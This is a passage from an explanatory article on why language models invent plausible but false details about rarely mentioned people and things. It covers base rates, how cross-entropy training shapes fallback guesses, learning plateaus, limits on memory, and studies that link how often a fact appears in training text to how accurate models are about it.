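# Why language models invent plausible details about rarely mentioned people and things

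## What does the frequency account of fabrication claim?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer questions about little-known people, works and places with false but plausible details. According to a common explanation, the frequency account, the training text mentioned these subjects too rarely for the model to learn specific facts about them, so the model fills in details typical of similar subjects.

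*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports what three models answered when asked for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek-R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). Kalai's actual thesis is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). All three wrong titles would suit a computer science thesis, and each came with a real university and a sensible year. GPT-4o gave the right university and missed the year by one, so it probably had some information about Kalai and filled in the rest.

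### Training and the long tail

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of internal numbers, so that the model predicts a huge body of text as well as possible. A later stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant using example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that graders prefer. The frequency account concerns closed-book answers, which a model gives from its parameters alone, without search or documents.

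Pretraining text doesn't label statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same research, contrasts spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn, with a pet's birthday, which no pattern predicts. A model can get the birthday right only by luck unless it has text that states it, and for most pets no such text exists.

The same shortage affects most named things. An entity is any particular person, work, place, organisation or other named thing, and its kind is the class it appears to belong to, such as French composers or chemistry papers. A few entities get an enormous share of the mentions in any large body of text. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its pretraining data, counts the hyperlinks to each entity in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. About 4.3 million entities have at least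 one link. Roughly three quarters of these have ten or fewer (993,000 have one, and 2.2 million have between two and ten), while only 13,000 have more than a thousand. The many entities with only a handful of mentions each are called the long tail.

There is no agreed cutoff for where the tail begins. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for text about rare entities, ranks entities by how many claims the database Wikidata holds about each one. Its tail is everything outside the top 20 percent of entities, which account for 80 percent of all claims. That includes the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel but not London or Google.

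A fabrication is a specific, false detail that a model presents as fact. "Hallucination" is broader and also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK. "Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it means producing false memories without intending to deceive. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) prefer "confabulation" for language models because "hallucination" implies sensory experience, which a model does not have.

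A fabrication is false by definition, so a count of fabrications will miss guesses that happen to be right. The philosophical article *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* contains the objection that the same confabulatory process can produce a true statement by luck. For example, a model that puts every obscure French composer's birth in Paris will sometimes be right.

### Two claims that can fail separately

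The frequency account claims that models fabricate most about entities that their training text rarely mentions. It also claims that they invent typical details, meaning values that are common under the base rates for that kind of entity. The base rates are how often each value of an attribute, such as birthplace, occurs among all entities of that kind.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, reports a strong inverse correlation between how often a fact appears in training and how often models get it wrong. It argues that models replace the rare answer with a statistically likely one, and gives the example of a model that predicts "peasant" for a person born in eighteenth-century France.

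The two claims need separate evidence. A model might invent typical details about famous people as often as about obscure ones, and then the claim about where errors occur would be wrong. Or its errors might be concentrated on obscure people but not match the base rates, which would contradict the claim about what the model invents.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) includes a test of three models on 600 entities, 200 in each of three popularity bands. DeepSeek V3.2's precision (the share of its statements that were correct) rose with popularity from 0.374 to 0.480, which fits the first claim. GPT-5.4's precision fell from 0.69 on the least popular entities to 0.622 on the most popular, and Llama 4 Scout's hardly changed. GPT-5.4 also recovered fewer of the known facts about the obscure entities, so it may have been more selective there. A reader who looked only at its precision would conclude that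 obscurity does no harm.

The second claim looks weakest for well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that an older model, Llama-3-8B, answered wrongly for 95 percent of the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 48 percent of the most-viewed, which fits the first claim well. But in some of the wrong answers, the model's internal representation of the subject was about as strong as in correct answers. These errors made up 1 percent of answers about the least-viewed subjects and 14 percent of answers about the most-viewed. They may come from something the model learned about the subject, with little influence from the base rates for that kind of subject.

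Neither claim explains why a model answers when it could decline. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Mentions of the entity and mentions of the fact

"Frequency" can refer to two counts. Entity frequency is how often the training text mentions an entity. Fact frequency is how often it states a particular fact about that entity, and this can be low even when the entity is famous. The dissertation example is probably a case of low fact frequency, since Kalai's name appears on many papers but few pages are likely to give his dissertation title. Kalai and colleagues remark that models seldom get the title of Einstein's dissertation wrong, and the statistical theorem in their paper is also based on counts of single facts.

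For the first claim, fact frequency is the better measure in principle, and some evidence suggests it is also the better predictor. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compares the popularity of the entity in the question, the popularity of the answer, and how often the two occur together. For questions about films and songs, this last measure predicted correct answers best, with partial correlations of up to 0.39, a moderate relationship. For questions about basketball, another measure did better in two of the models.

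The number of times an entity and a fact appear together doesn't determine accuracy on its own either. Suppose a film has 100 mentions, 50 of them alongside its director, and a singer has 5,000 mentions, 50 of them alongside her birthplace. The director appears in half of the film's mentions and the birthplace in 1% of the singer's. *Popular but Wrong* divides joint mentions by all mentions of the entity and finds that, at similar joint counts, a higher ratio goes with higher accuracy.

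Outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training text, so researchers often estimate frequency from proxies such as Wikipedia page views or the number of Wikidata statements. Both are measured per entity, so they don't show how often a particular fact about that entity appears. If a model gets a rarely stated fact about a popular entity wrong, a study using these proxies will classify the error by the entity's popularity, and the error will seem to contradict the first claim.

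### Four senses of "plausible"

People nearly always describe fabrications as plausible, and the word can mean at least four things. A detail may be of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace. It may be common for that kind of person or thing. It may fit the name cue, which is whatever the form of a name suggests about the answer. Or a reader may find it believable.

This entry and the person it describes are both invented: "Ji-won Pak (Paris, 1951 – Guéret, 2009), French composer, studied at the Paris Conservatoire and began to teach there in 1962." The table shows how the four tests apply to three of the entry's details and to a different birthplace that a model might have given.

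| Detail | Right type | Common for the kind | Fits the name | Believable to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Paris | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Born in Seoul (alternative) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Died in Guéret | yes | no | no bearing | yes |
| Began to teach in 1962 | yes | yes | no bearing | no |

Paris is an obvious guess for a French composer's birthplace, but Seoul is a likelier guess for one with a Korean name. Few French composers will have died in Guéret, a small town in central France, though hardly any reader would question it. The year 1962 is unremarkable for a twentieth-century composer, but Pak would have been eleven then.

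Only the second test bears directly on the frequency account. A model that picked place names at random would pass the first. Whether a fabrication is believable depends as much on the reader as on the model, just as a patient's false story depends on the listener as well as the patient. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a man, MG, who was waiting for a scan and told the radiologist that he had accompanied a friend to the hospital that day. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing, because the story was odd only to someone who knew MG's situation.

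The name cue raises a different problem. A model can give Pak's birthplace as Seoul without any information about Pak; it may be using the base rates of a narrower kind, composers with Korean names. This is reasonable behaviour, but it shows that the second claim is somewhat vague, since almost any answer is typical of some kind if the kind is narrow enough. A fair test has to fix the kind before looking at the answers. The three dissertation titles are believable and of the right type, but three titles are too few to show whether they are common for the kind.

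### Rival explanations

The frequency account has at least three rivals: random error, deliberate deception, and failure to retrieve something that the model has stored.

If the errors were random, invented values would spread evenly over everything of the right type, and a hamlet would turn up as a birthplace as often as a capital. Varying answers to the same question don't show that the errors are random, because a model that samples from the base rates gives varying answers too. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Telling the two explanations apart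 requires looking at the distribution over many answers. Birthplaces or occupations would suit this test better than birthdays, whose base rates are nearly flat.

To deceive, a model must have the true answer available and give a false one for some gain. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such cases, where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, from confabulation. If deception were the cause, we would expect the model to give the true answer once the gain disappeared, and there would be no particular reason for the falsehoods to mostly involve rarely mentioned entities.

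Retrieval failure is the most serious of the three rival explanations, because it also predicts more errors on rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer separate questions about it, phrased differently and asked in both directions, from subject to answer and from answer to subject. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

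Popularity affected recall far more than encoding. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent in the most-viewed group and 63.3 percent in the least-viewed group. If this holds generally, the first step of the frequency account needs rewording, because rare mention leaves many facts stored but hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about a thesis title that appears on a handful of pages.

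A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. But the cue may give away part of the answer, since a model with only base rates could turn "Carnegie" into "Carnegie Mellon" without any information about the person. To check for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same answer type and equal prior probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. So at least some of the errors seem to be retrieval failures, though the share that the cue corrects may overstate how many.

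Retrieval failure is compatible with the second claim, however. If a model cannot retrieve a stored fact and answers anyway, it could still give the typical value instead.

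## Why does training lead a model to the typical answer when it lacks the specific one?

Models tend towards typical details because of the quantity that pretraining minimises. At each position in the training text, the training algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50 percent and about 4.3 bits if it was 5 percent. The average over the text is the cross-entropy loss.

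### The best guess without information

Suppose half of a group of composers were born in Paris, a quarter in Lyon and a quarter in Dijon. In training, a model has to predict the city after "X was born in", where X is one of these composers and the model has no other information about X. If it gives each city a probability of one third, its average loss is 1.58 bits. If it gives Paris 90 percent and the other two 5 percent each, the average loss is 2.24 bits, because the loss is large for every composer from Lyon or Dijon. The average loss is lowest, at 1.5 bits, when the model gives the cities 50, 25 and 25 percent.

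The same holds for any true distribution p and any prediction q:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of p, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is, and the model can't change it. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution. If the model has no information about the individual, that distribution is the base rates for that kind of person or thing, and the remaining loss is the entropy of those base rates, the no-knowledge baseline. A model with a lower loss than this must have learned something about particular individuals.

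A model almost always has some information. The surrounding sentence may show that X wrote operas in the nineteenth century, and the name may hint at a country. These cues make the birthplace easier to predict, so training rewards the model for using them. The relevant kind is then the narrowest one the model can identify from the cues, which partly settles how narrow a kind should be.

The loss argument is about probabilities, but a chatbot has to give one answer. If it samples from its probabilities, half of the obscure composers in the example will come from Paris. If it always picks the likeliest city, all of them will. Few biographies break off to say that the birthplace is unknown, so the same argument gives that continuation little probability. (Post-training can change the default.)

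### How mentions shift the guess

Most entities in the long tail have a few mentions, so the model has something to go on. A simple formula shows how the guess might move from the kind to the individual as mentions accumulate:

P(v) = (n_v + a·π_v) / (n + a)

Here n is the number of mentions that state the composer's birthplace, n_v is the number that give it as v, and π_v is the base rate of v. The weight of the prior, a, is the number of extra mentions that the base rates count as. Statisticians get the same expression when they update a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of representing uncertainty about proportions. The formula is an idealisation and doesn't describe the network, which stores no such counts.

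Suppose a composer was born in Dijon. Suppose also that the base rate is 2 percent for Dijon and 30 percent for Paris, that a is 20, and that every mention is correct.

| Mentions of the birthplace | Probability of Dijon | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 30% |
| 5 | 21.6% | 24% |
| 50 | 72% | 8.6% |
| 500 | 96% | 1.2% |

After five mentions, the probability of Dijon is more than ten times its starting value, but Paris is still more likely. Dijon overtakes Paris at the sixth mention, because n must exceed 20 × (0.30 − 0.02) = 5.6. Just below that point, the model has learned a good deal about the composer but its top answer is still the typical one, so a small hint might be enough to bring out the right answer.

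The value of 20 is arbitrary. A person who read the same birthplace in two reliable sources would probably believe it, so a large value of a better describes slow learning than sensible doubt. In one of their proofs, Kalai and colleagues use the opposite extreme, an idealised learner that reproduces any fact it has seen even once. For an unseen fact, it abstains at the correct rate and otherwise picks evenly among the plausible answers. In the formula, this means a is close to zero and the base rates are flat.

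Real models seem to need many more than one exposure to learn a fact. In experiments on artificial text, Allen-Zhu and Li found near-perfect memorisation after about 1,000 exposures to a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports consistent results for models with 360 million parameters trained on natural text, with invented facts inserted at controlled rates. Studies that estimate exposure from mentions of the entity have found much slower learning, possibly because many of those mentions leave out the fact. If so, n must measure how often the fact appears, because using how often the entity appears will make models seem to learn more slowly than they do.

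### Three phases of learning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process from the start of training, using biographies of fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The attributes are independent of one another and of the name, so a model can't infer one from another. A program writes each biography by filling in one sentence template per attribute and shuffling the sentences.

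The standard model was a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with 8 layers and 44 million parameters. The standard population was 64,000 people, and the training settings imply about 32 biographies for each. For every person, Zucchet and colleagues held back 5 of the 25 templates per attribute for testing, so the model couldn't do well by repeating a memorised sentence.

The program drew each value evenly from a fixed list, so all 800 cities are equally likely birthplaces. A model that knows the list but not where a person was born can therefore reach an average loss of log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits, at best on that attribute.

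Learning went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned which values go with which attribute, and its loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline. It had learned that a birthplace is one of 800 cities, but not who was born where. In the second phase, its loss stayed at that baseline for a long time, and it gave almost no correct answers. In the third, it began to connect people with their attributes.

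The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. The training algorithm may get stuck in a nearly flat region of the loss, or the model may need several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes belong to that person. The near-linear growth favours the second explanation, because each person comes up less often in a larger population. The phases also appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in one with a different architecture.

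A mathematical result points the same way. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a simplified transformer that answers from a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as "capital". They proved that if there are many more subjects than relations, the network goes through a stage in which it predicts from the relation alone. Asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name the capital of a random country. It makes sense that the network learns to use the relation first, because each relation occurs with every subject and so appears in far more examples than any one subject does.

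The experiment had 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. The loss began at log 32 (5 bits), the same as guessing among all 32 answers. It paused at log 8 (3 bits), the same as guessing among the 8 answers of the right type, and then fell to zero. The proof assumes a simpler form of attention than real models have, but the experiment also showed the intermediate stage with standard attention.

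### What changes during the plateau

The loss hardly moves during the plateau, but the network is changing. Attention is the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the attention pattern is how much weight each earlier token gets. Earlier research on similar tasks suggests that recall works as follows:

1. An early attention layer combines the parts of a name into one representation at the last name token.
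2. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, act as a lookup table from that representation to facts about the person.
3. A late attention layer selects the requested attribute and makes it available where the model has to predict the value.

Without the last step, the model learns slowly from its mistakes. When it gets a birthplace wrong, the correction spreads over irrelevant words and little of it reaches the name, where the fact has to be stored. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the plateau lasts until the model has built this circuit.

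Researchers used attention patching to test whether the plateau is the time the circuit takes to form. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. Then they trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns throughout training with those of one saved copy. If the hypothesis is right, a model that receives finished patterns should skip the plateau, and it did. Apart from the very first copies, later copies led to faster learning than earlier ones.

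The exception was attention patterns from 500 or 1,000 steps into training, which were worse than those of an untrained model. At that point the model attends mostly to the words that indicate the attribute and very little to the name. This is enough to learn the base rates, but it slows down learning about individuals. Attention to names then rises through the plateau. The patching experiment is good evidence that attention patterns cause the delay, but the evidence that this particular circuit is responsible is weaker because it is correlational.

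*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar plateau in Pythia, a family of open language models, and extra biographies of each person didn't remove it. During the plateau, answers to questions that shared a template clustered together, which suggests the template influenced the answers more than the name did. The model had finished learning the template words and barely begun to learn the names.

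In these experiments, early mentions had no visible effect for any person, because the model had not yet built the circuit that all recall depends on. Zucchet and colleagues even say that the final model doesn't retain data from before the end of the plateau. The formula doesn't account for any of this, since it implies that the first mention of a composer's birthplace already shifts the guess.

### Rare people and limited memory

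Once the circuit exists, how often each person appears in training affects how well the model learns about them. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the rest. Based on the training settings, that is roughly 89 biographies per celebrity and 11 for each of the others. The model became confident and correct about the celebrities and was right about half the time about everyone else. Further training on the others alone raised its accuracy on them to nearly 70 percent, so at least part of the problem was too little exposure.

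The network learned more slowly than the formula implies. With equal base rates, the formula puts the right city ahead of all the others after one correct mention, whatever the value of a. The network saw each fact about eleven times and still got half of them wrong.

Mentioning some people much more often than others also helped by shortening the plateau, probably because the model formed the circuit sooner from the frequent names and could then use it for the others. But too much imbalance led to overfitting. What a model learns about an obscure person therefore depends partly on how often the text mentions other people.

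Limited memory is a separate reason for losing rare facts. Nichani and colleagues derive a lower bound on the loss of any model with B bits of memory. If each fact has M equally likely answers, storing one takes log M bits, so the model can store about B / log M facts. The bound corresponds to storing the most frequent facts and guessing the rest, with the same loss on those as a model that knew nothing about them. With 800 possible birthplaces, a million bits would hold the birthplaces of the roughly 104,000 most frequently mentioned people, and the model would use the base rates for everyone else.

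*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) models text in which the frequencies of facts follow a power law, with a long tail of rare ones. According to *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), this kind of analysis explains why a model with limited capacity would favour common facts. The 2026 paper also describes research in which random facts competed with more structured data for capacity, and a small change in the mixture could abruptly change which of them was worth storing.

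Because its memory is limited, a model can be unreliable even on facts that its training text contained. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) formally distinguishes this distortion of seen facts from guesses about unseen ones, and combines both in a lower bound on error. It claims only that compression is one of several causes of error. Compression may be a minor cause for the largest current models on facts from Wikipedia, since Calderon and colleagues found nearly all such facts encoded in GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro.

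### Overconfidence about people the model never saw

The experiments so far fit the simple account that the model learns the base rates first and departs from them only for people it has seen often enough. But Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who weren't in the training data. The ideal prediction for these people is the base rates, or 1 in 800 for each city. Shortly after the plateau ended, as the model began to learn about individuals, its loss on these unseen people rose above the no-knowledge baseline because it was giving too much probability to particular wrong answers.

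Suppose a model gives one city a 50 percent probability for no good reason and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 799. Its average loss is about 10.6 bits, one bit more than if it had given every city the same probability. The real model was less confident about unseen people than about seen ones.

The training loss rewards specific predictions about names in the training text, but it doesn't measure predictions about names outside that text. An unseen name shares its parts with many stored names, so the model's lookup may well return details that belong to someone else. This explanation is a guess, and Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the answer.

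Zucchet and colleagues also tried increasing the population gradually during training, and it made little difference to the overconfidence. This addresses a possible objection to using a fixed population of 64,000 people. Natural text introduces new names all the time, so being overconfident at each first mention would increase the model's loss, but a fixed population provides no such pressure once everyone has appeared.

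A trained model can do worse than guess from base rates, which are the best guide to an unknown person. Its answers about any one name may vary much less than the base rates would predict, so that it gives the same wrong city again and again.

The invented details could still be typical overall. If the model borrows its answers from people in the training data, and 30 percent of those people were born in Paris, then about 30 percent of the borrowed birthplaces will be Paris too. Each answer would be overconfident, but together the answers would match the base rates. Testing this would require asking about many unknown people, as well as asking many times about one of them. The artificial biographies can't settle whether models drift towards typical values, because each city is equally common in them and so none is typical.

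Overconfidence may also be the best that a model with limited memory can do. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat factual memory as the task of judging whether a statement is one of the stored facts, when true statements are rare among the plausible ones. They compare this to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that recognises everything stored in it but also accepts some things that aren't. Their theorem implies that, even with perfect data and optimal training, the most efficient use of limited memory is to give some false statements high confidence rather than to abstain or forget. The result doesn't require the false statements to be typical, so it explains a fabrication's confidence better than its content.

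### Predictions on unfamiliar inputs

Some other neural networks come closer to the ideal fallback. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs that differed increasingly from their training data, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards a constant. This was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its base rate in the training data.

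The pattern held across eight datasets and three loss functions, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a weak signal inside the network. A trained network's weights respond strongly to a narrow range of internal patterns, and unfamiliar inputs mostly fall outside that range. Their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constants, called bias terms, dominate the output. In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, the bias terms alone came close to the optimal constant solution.

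Whether a model falls back on a cautious answer depends on its training objective. In one experiment, a network could classify a photograph into one of ten classes or abstain. It earned 1 point for a correct class, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network that learned to predict these rewards fell back on abstaining as the photographs got noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because its training labels were always classes and it fell back on a distribution over them. Ordinary pretraining is similar to the standard classifier's training, because the text nearly always continues with some answer.

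Zucchet and colleagues may have found overconfidence instead because their unseen people weren't very unfamiliar. The names came from the same lists of first, middle and last names as those in the training data, so every part of them had already appeared in training. The trend that Kang and colleagues describe depends on distance from the training data, and a new combination of common names may be too close for the signal to fade. If so, a model would give predictions near the base rates for a very strange name and would be more likely to make a confident mistake about an ordinary-sounding one. Neither experiment tests this directly. Kang and colleagues also worked mainly with image classifiers, and their only text dataset was Amazon reviews.

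*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds a related tendency in language models. The less confident a model is about the next token, the closer its prediction comes to the overall frequencies of tokens in the text. The paper also identifies individual neurons that push the prediction in that direction. But overall token frequencies, which are high for words like "the" and "of", are a much cruder default than the base rates for a particular kind of thing, such as composers' birthplaces. The finding supports a general pull towards common outputs but doesn't explain how a model settles on Paris.

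### Larger models and natural text

The clearest evidence for the three phases comes from small models and artificial text. Work on larger models suggests that they also learn crude statistics before specific facts.

*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked factual recall in 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. The model reached 80 percent accuracy by the fifth snapshot on questions whose answer is a place, but not until the fourteenth on questions whose answer is a person's name. The correct name was often among the ten most likely answers well before it ranked first. The model seems to narrow down the candidates before it can pick one, which roughly fits the formula. However, the study measured only the first token of each answer, and a common first name could reach the top ten without any knowledge of the person.

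Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked how OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters learned to compare two entities, for example to say which of two countries is larger. At first the models tended to choose the entity that the training text mentioned more often. Later they favoured a position in the question, such as the first entity named, and some then began to compare the actual values. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, mention frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that ask for the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer.

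On the country area question, only the models with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare the values. The two smaller models kept using the position shortcut for the rest of training. So a model that is too small to learn the alternative can keep using a shortcut even after training on a very large amount of text.

Chan and colleagues also ran a causal test with models of 163 million parameters. When they evened out how often the text mentioned each country, the early preference for frequent countries became much weaker. Comparing two countries is a different task from recalling a fact, though, and a preference for the more frequent country isn't a base rate for any attribute. The experiment supports the idea that models learn simple statistics first, but it doesn't show that they fall back on typical values when recall fails.

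Models also recall frequent facts better than rare ones in natural training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that this gap appears early in pretraining and grows as training continues. But *LMEnt*, which compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, found that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. Between checkpoints, they forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in the interval and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. The formula can't reproduce this forgetting, because under the formula another correct mention always makes the right answer more likely.

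## Do models fabricate more about entities they saw less often?

Models give more wrong answers about things that their training text rarely mentions. Researchers have found this with trivia questions, biographies and American case law, and experiments that alter the training text suggest that frequency is at least part of the cause. But in most of these studies, the model was expected to answer every question. When a model is allowed to decline, its fabrication rate depends on both how much it has learned and how often it answers, and the rate can fall as the questions get more obscure.

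### Ways of counting mentions

The most direct method is to count mentions in the training text. An entity linker is a program that matches each name in a text to an entry in a database such as Wikidata, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran a linker over 2.1 terabytes of text. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. If the question is where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts therefore estimate how often the fact appears in the text rather than how often the entity does.

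The count is a rough estimate, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025) notes that entity linkers also often struggle with obscure names, so the counts are probably least reliable for rarely mentioned entities. Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question with a count of zero as a likely linking error, so their results don't cover facts that the training text never states.

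Exact-match search doesn't need an entity linker. Infini-gram, a search tool for very large corpora, uses an index called a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this index, so the tool can count them quickly even in trillions of tokens. But because it only counts strings, it misses references like "she" and "the composer" and any spelling the researcher didn't search for, and it lumps together everyone who shares a name.

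Neither method works on private training text, but a public corpus may be a fair substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts across five public corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one large collection of web text is probably rare in another.

Wikipedia page views are much easier to collect. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses them because linking entities over billions of tokens takes a huge amount of computation and can still give noisy estimates. However, page views measure how often people look a subject up, not how much people have written about it. An actor in a new hit series may get millions of views before much text about her exists.

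*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) compared cases from three levels of US federal court. People presumably write more about a Supreme Court case than about a district court case, so a court's rank is a plausible proxy for how often a model saw the case in training. But three levels make a coarse measure, and the courts differ in other ways that affect how hard the questions are.

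### Accuracy and relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, whose training text is public. Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, followed by the test question, so nothing in it encouraged the model to decline. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) correctly answered 25 percent of questions that had about ten relevant training documents and more than 55 percent of those that had about 10,000. The other models showed the same trend, as did results on a second set of questions.

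Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning the entity in the question also predicted accuracy, except when the question's two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Accuracy on those questions is low for all entities, which leaves little variation to explain, but the result fits the idea that accuracy depends mainly on how often the training text states the fact. Entity frequency would then predict errors mainly because the text states more facts about famous entities.

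Questions about rare facts are not harder to understand than other questions. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who could read the relevant background text. The annotators did best on the questions with few relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend. GPT-Neo also did better on these questions when the prompt included the right paragraph from Wikipedia.

Rarely mentioned entities could still be harder to learn for reasons that go along with rarity. Badhe and colleagues describe low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for a fact to belong to the long tail, and they list traits that tend to accompany it, such as a minority language, a specialised field or a distant period. They also note that tokenizers, which split text into units for the model to process, break rare names into many fragments. A correlation between mentions and accuracy can't separate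 these influences from the effect of the number of mentions itself.

### Changing the training text

Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on causation. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. This removed about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

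This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers, but the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training affected those questions too. A cleaner test would have compared them with questions about equally common facts whose documents stayed in. The experiment is also uninformative about rare facts, because both models did badly on them and deleting documents could lower accuracy only slightly.

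Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial biographies and controlled how many times each fact appeared, usually in varying wording. They estimated how many bits of knowledge a model stored per parameter, rather than scoring individual answers. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

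The attributes of one of these fictional people take up roughly 48 bits. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the attributes of about four million people after 1,000 exposures to each, or about two million after 100 exposures.

The 1,000 exposures in these results are what it takes to fill a model to its limit. A model with spare capacity may learn a fact from far fewer, as the small network that Zucchet and colleagues trained often did.

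The number of exposures needed also depends on the rest of the training text. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with junk text, at seven junk tokens for every useful one. The junk reduced the model's capacity for the useful facts most when those facts appeared least often. Capacity fell to a twentieth of its junk-free level with 100 exposures to each fact, to a third with 300, and to about three quarters with 1,000.

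When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much like a web address identifying a page from Wikipedia, the loss in stored knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though the number of exposures stayed the same. So exposure has a causal effect on what a model stores, but no fixed number of mentions guarantees that a model will learn a fact. A fact that appears 100 times on clearly reliable sites may be easier to learn than one that appears 100 times among spam.

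Both sets of experiments measure what a model has learned. Neither measures how often it would invent an answer if it could decline.

### Popular questions and rare biographies

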